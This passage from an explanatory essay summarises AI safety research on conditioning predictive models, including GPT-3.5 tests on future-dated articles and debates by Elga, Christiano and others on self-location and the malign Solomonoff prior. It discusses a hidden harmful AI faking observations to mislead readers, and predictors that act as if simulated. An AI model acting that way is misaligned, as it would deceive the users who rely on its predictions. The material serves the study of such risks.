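| 1 in a million | 9% | 45% | 36% | 9% |

Requests for more impressive results fall further down the table. A cure for every cancer is much harder to discover than a new test for one cancer, but a novelist can write about either.

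The probabilities of the rival explanations can also change over time. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. The best explanation for such a game in 1990 was two brilliant human players, but one played in 2022 was almost certainly the work of a computer. As AI systems improve, a model has more reason to attribute any outstanding work to one of them.

The model might instead find an ordinary explanation for an improbably good paper. It could infer that it is predicting a world where research on the subject is further along, which would make an excellent paper less surprising. Hubinger and colleagues think this could limit how improbable the paper seems, and so how odd the predictions become.

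They also expect fiction to be a minor problem, because the user can condition on further observations. She could add that the paper stayed online after April Fools' Day, that experts analyzed it in detail, and that well-known researchers signed statements endorsing it. But evidence against one rival explanation can support another. For the second row of the table, suppose that signed endorsements accompany one genuine paper in ten, one test in ten and one piece of fiction in 1,000. An AI trying to convince people that the paper is true would always supply them. Adding the endorsements cuts fiction's share from 4.5 percent to 0.04 percent, but raises an AI author's share from 0.9 percent to about 9 percent.

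Developers could also label every training document with its date and web address, so that a user could condition on those labels directly. The model might still assign some probability to a label being wrong. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that developers commit to using only genuine labels in training.

### What GPT-3.5 made of future dates

A model that has never seen a document from the future has some reason to think that a document with a future date is fake. Hubinger and colleagues looked for signs of this by showing a version of GPT-3.5 excerpts from newspaper articles and asking whether they were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022, including some it had accepted with earlier dates.

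The model correctly treated articles with future dates as suspect, since nobody could have published them yet, but it did not seem to be reasoning carefully. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted reports of success in the midterm elections in years without midterms, and of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They noted that a model like this, conditioned on a paper from 2035, would predict what somebody today would write as a paper from 2035.

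The same habit would lead to mistakes in ordinary use. People keep using a model after its training data end, so a true news report from the following year would have the same kind of date as the fakes. But these were informal tests without published rates, and GPT-3.5 is too old to be much of a guide to current models.

GPT-3.5 also produced an example of the AI-author hypothesis. It wrote a short essay on the future of AI and credited it at the end to an AI writer. When Hubinger and colleagues asked it to put the author's name at the start instead, it gave the name Sophia. In the first case, it may have correctly inferred from the finished essay that an AI had written it. It may also have learned that author lines usually come at the end when the author is an AI, or later training by its developers may have made it more inclined to describe itself as an AI.

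### When the model knows that it is reading a prompt

Usually, a user did make up the text. A model that infers this could predict what would follow if the text were real, which is what the user wants, or it could predict what the user would have typed next and produce a longer prompt.

A user could try to hide that she made the text up. Hubinger and colleagues consider using a second model to filter out unconvincing forgeries, but doubt this would be enough, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. For example, RSA-2048 is a very large number whose factors nobody has published. If a newspaper from the future printed them, anyone could confirm them by multiplication, but a forger today would have to leave them out. A small mistake can also completely change the model's interpretation. If a video subtly violates the laws of physics, the model may infer that it is animated.

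Hubinger and colleagues put more hope in training a model to recognize that it has received a prompt and still answer as if the text were real. They expect developers to work on this anyway, since a model that only extends its users' questions is of little use. Such a model separates what it has learned, that a user typed the page, from what it supposes, that the page is real. But it still has to infer how a real page like this came to exist, and an AI author remains a possible explanation.

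The people in the predicted world may become suspicious too. Hubinger and colleagues imagine running a company by having a model simulate interviews with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might notice that his answers were being used and conclude that he was in a simulation. Nobody knows how he would respond, and his response would affect the advice.

### A limit on how unusual the condition can be

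Hubinger and colleagues worry most about an AI author with harmful aims. Even a rough prediction of what such an AI would write could mislead readers, and the model can assign some probability to this kind of author even if its training data contains no examples of one.

Suppose the model assigns a prior of one in 1,000 to such an AI already existing in secret and being able to produce whatever observation the user asks for. The likelihood of the observation is then about one on this hypothesis. If ordinary events would produce the observation with a probability of less than one in 1,000, the AI becomes the more likely explanation. Hubinger and colleagues treat this threshold as a floor on how improbable a condition can safely be. The floor corresponds to setting d, the accepted chance that the AI produced the observation, at 50 percent, which is generous. With d at 1 percent, the condition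 would need an ordinary probability of about one in ten, so the user could hardly ask for anything unusual.

One way to reduce the danger is to add a condition, such as a disaster at computer chip factories, that makes it less likely that anyone later builds powerful AI, including harmful AI. But this condition is also one more improbable event, which a hidden AI could have faked. The table uses a prior of one in 10,000 for the hidden AI and invented figures for everything else.

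| Added condition | Its probability | Chance that a newly built AI wrote the text | Chance that a hidden AI faked everything | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Moderate chip shortage | 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Near-total loss of chip production | 1 in 10,000 | under 0.01% | 50% | 50% |

Conditioning on a moderate shortage helps, but a catastrophe makes matters much worse. Hubinger and colleagues even consider conditioning on a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive, because they think nuclear war is not so unlikely. But if the model had a detailed theory of international politics under which a major war was nearly impossible, a condition that seemed safe to the user would fall far below the probability floor.

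The floor would be lower for a model trained only on older documents, because a secret AI was less likely to exist then, but this would mean giving up a lot of useful data. The user could instead keep the recent data and ask the model about a different past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. But the data shows that there was no such war, so the model might infer that a report of one is fiction, or that somebody has tampered with the historical record.

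Splitting the work into smaller requests creates other problems. If the user gives the model a year of predicted research and asks it to continue, she is conditioning on a year's work appearing overnight, which is less probable than the same work appearing over a year. She could instead ask for many separate pieces, each fairly probable. But if each answer has an independent 1 percent chance of coming from a harmful AI, the chance that at least one of 100 answers does is about 63 percent. That chance stays at 1 percent if the model's information already settles whether such an AI exists and only the user is unsure, because then either all the answers come from it or none do.

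Hubinger and colleagues recommend against asking a model for more than it can produce. A user could list conditions from most to least probable, work down the list, and stop when the answers no longer improve. Going further would not improve the answers, but it would make the model more likely to infer an AI author.

### Choosing the condition at random

An observation supports a rival explanation only to the extent that the explanation predicts that particular observation. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a hidden AI would know what users were going to ask for. They note that the floor would fall in proportion if the AI matched the observation less reliably. Users might therefore seem able to protect themselves by being unpredictable.

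Suppose a user lists eight conditions, any one of which would be useful. Each would ordinarily have a one in 1,000 chance of holding, and no two can hold together. She picks one at random. An AI that had to arrange events beforehand would match her choice only one time in eight, so observing that the chosen condition holds multiplies the odds of the AI hypothesis by 125 instead of 1,000.

Drawing lots is better than naming one condition in advance, but a vaguer request would protect her just as well. If she conditions on at least one of the eight being true, the ordinary probability is eight in 1,000. An AI could make at least one true every time, so the odds again grow by a factor of 125. If the eight conditions could all hold together, drawing lots might not help at all, because the AI could bring about every one of them without having to guess which would be drawn. The user's best policy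 is therefore to specify no more than she needs.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

A predictor can also assign some probability to being in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues think this possibility sets a second minimum on how probable a condition must be to be safe, and that using older data doesn't lower it. Calculating this minimum requires deciding how confident a reasoner should be that it is the original and not a copy, a question philosophers have discussed with human examples.

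In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga imagines Dr. Evil in a battle station on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. An organization that never lies sends him a message saying it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the station, with exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. The duplicate will be tortured unless the duplicate surrenders. Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to a duplicate, but he doesn't want to be tortured himself. Elga argues that he should think it equally likely that he is Dr. Evil or the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

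Elga's rule is that if one possible world contains several people whose experiences are indistinguishable, each should consider himself equally likely to be any of them. The rule applies only within a single world, so it doesn't require anyone to give equal probability to the ordinary world and a different world in which he is a deluded brain in a vat. Elga considers such a requirement absurd. He thinks people can reasonably give very little probability to a hypothesis that most of what they believe about the world is false. But a person who is already sure that the world contains copies of him has no similar reason to dismiss the hypothesis that he is one of them.

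His argument for equal division uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads and duplicate him whatever the result. When he wakes up, he doesn't know how the coin landed or whether he is Al. Elga makes three claims:

1. His probability for heads should be 10 percent.
2. It should still be 10 percent if he learns that he is Al, because the toss had nothing to do with the duplication.
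3. It should also be 10 percent if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Claims 2 and 3 together imply that "tails, and I am Al" and "tails, and I am the duplicate" are equally probable. Given claim 1, the same is true for heads, so he should give each identity a probability of one half.

Claim 3 is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a version of the story in which only Al wakes up after heads and only the duplicate wakes up after tails. Elga says that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin.

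Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that this assumes what Elga wants to prove. Suppose the man who wakes up would otherwise be 90 percent sure that he is Al. Given the new arrangement, his probability for heads should be:

0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

It stays at 10 percent only if he started with equal confidence in the two identities. Azhar and colleagues still think equal confidence is reasonable when nothing favors either identity, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender. They deny only that Elga has proved it. Elga replied by email that he could treat claim 3 as a premise credible on its own, but they don't find it credible on its own.

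Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, also attacks the argument, comparing it to the mistake of keeping the first door in the Monty Hall problem, where a game-show host opens a losing door and the contestant doubles her chance of winning by switching. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that rules like Elga's confuse risk with uncertainty. The coin has a known chance of landing heads, but Al has no known chance of being the duplicate, and he may not be in a position to assign a precise number.

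### A predictor that may be simulated

In *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, Christiano applies this kind of reasoning to an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He supposes that, with probability q, somebody runs N simulations of the AI in exactly its present state. The AI could use more than one method to estimate the chance that it is being simulated.

It could compare the expected number of simulated copies, qN, with the one real copy:

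P(simulated) = qN / (qN + 1)

Or it could first ask whether the simulations exist, and then divide its confidence equally among the copies, as Elga's rule recommends:

P(simulated) = q × N / (N + 1)

If q is one in 1,000 and N is a million, the first formula gives 99.9 percent and the second gives 0.1 percent. The AI could also ignore the possibility of simulations.

The second formula may be much less safe than it looks because, as Christiano points out, q may depend on the AI's own behavior. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the simulations run regardless, and that they also run if the AI acts as though it were simulated, which it does with a probability equal to its confidence that it is simulated. If that confidence starts at 0.1 percent, q rises to about 0.2 percent, which raises the confidence, which raises q again. The confidence and q agree only when the AI is about 99.9 percent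 sure that it is simulated, so the choice of formula no longer makes much difference.

Christiano's replies are mostly about engineering. Developers could train the AI on many computers but keep the results from only one, so that it learns to expect to be on that one. He doubts this would work, because the AI might learn some other way of identifying the copy whose results are kept. A more promising idea is to add a second system that calls a human whenever it estimates even a 0.0001 percent chance that the user would judge an action to be a critical failure. This system could be almost certain that it was in a simulation and still call a human, as long as it assigned a probability of about one in a million to being in the real world. Twenty coin flips' worth of evidence is enough to support a probability of that size.

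Christiano is most hopeful about designs that depend on how the AI thinks. The person the AI imitates doesn't wonder whether she is a simulation before answering an email, and the AI could simply predict what she would do, even if it knew that simulated copies of itself might exist. He admits that he can't rule the problem out but thinks it probably isn't a deal-breaker, partly because fairly weak systems should show signs of it long before it becomes dangerous.

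Christiano (2015), in *We can imagine two regimes*, considers an AI that comes to think it is simulated. Designers can limit the damage if the AI makes only a few mistakes before people correct it, but if it is 99.999 percent sure, it could make tens of thousands. He would call that a failure of learning, since an AI that had wrongly predicted a simulation a hundred times should have noticed the pattern.

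Yudkowsky asked in reply whether this would be an error. If somebody really is running a million simulated copies, nearly every copy that believes it is simulated is right, and a method that removes only false beliefs would not remove this one. Christiano answered that giving every observer equal weight is the learning failure, and that calling the belief true or false assumes too much philosophy. Both points seem fair. The simulated copies would be correct, but the designer needs the one real copy to act on the assumption that it is real.

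### Simulations in Solomonoff induction

The dispute is sharpest over Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data. It gives shorter programs more weight, as *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with about 1,000 times the weight. No physical computer could run it exactly, but theorists use it as a model of very general reasoning.

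Christiano argued in 2016 that the shortest explanations of some data might describe universes whose inhabitants simulate the predictor and may later interfere with the data it receives. To explain a camera's output, a program has to specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions, and the camera's location. Specifying the location could take many bits. A program for a universe full of simulators might need fewer, because simulators would have reasons to single out cameras whose output affects important decisions.

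The forum post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes how its author came to take the argument seriously. He had assumed that if an ideal reasoner believed it was in a simulation, people should believe the same. But Solomonoff induction doesn't represent itself as a computation running inside the world it predicts. It treats data as if they could just as well come from the middle of a star, so it assigns a low probability to data from a camera on an inhabited planet. People know that anyone who reasons about the universe is part of it, so such data don't surprise them. Assigning these data too low a probability could give simulators an unfair advantage.

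In the same discussion, Wei Dai argued that the sheer number of simulations could make up for the lack of any such advantage. If each simulation had about the same weight as the real planet, a trillion simulations run by one civilization would outweigh it a trillion to one. But the post points out that the simulators' universe must have simple laws, produce intelligent life fairly early and provide enormous computing power, and that its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. Each time the predictor forecasts interference and none occurs, the hypothesis loses weight, though perhaps slowly. The post finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but its guess is that simulations probably wouldn't distort the predictions in practice.

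In the post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the writer says the argument never made sense to them. The discussion that followed covered whether simulators could understand such a predictor well enough to influence it without the computing power to run it. Someone replied that gaps like this are very common, since different methods of solving the same problem vary enormously in efficiency.

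A commenter on *Changing my mind* defended a version of the method that real computers could in principle run, because it considers only programs below a certain length and running time. If some efficient program 100 bits long predicts the data well, the method's total error is guaranteed to exceed that program's by at most 100 bits. Being 99.9 percent sure of something false adds about ten bits of error, so a false belief in simulators could cause only about ten mistakes that confident. This supports Christiano's hope that an AI would learn from its errors.

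Another commenter objected that the guarantee covers only predictions that are eventually tested against data. A program could predict everyday events perfectly and still be wrong about situations that are unlikely to arise, just as the trader in Garrabrant's market was wrong about the action the agent never took. If a user conditions on a paper from 2035 that nobody will write, no later observation can show that the model's continuation is wrong, so the limit on its errors doesn't apply.
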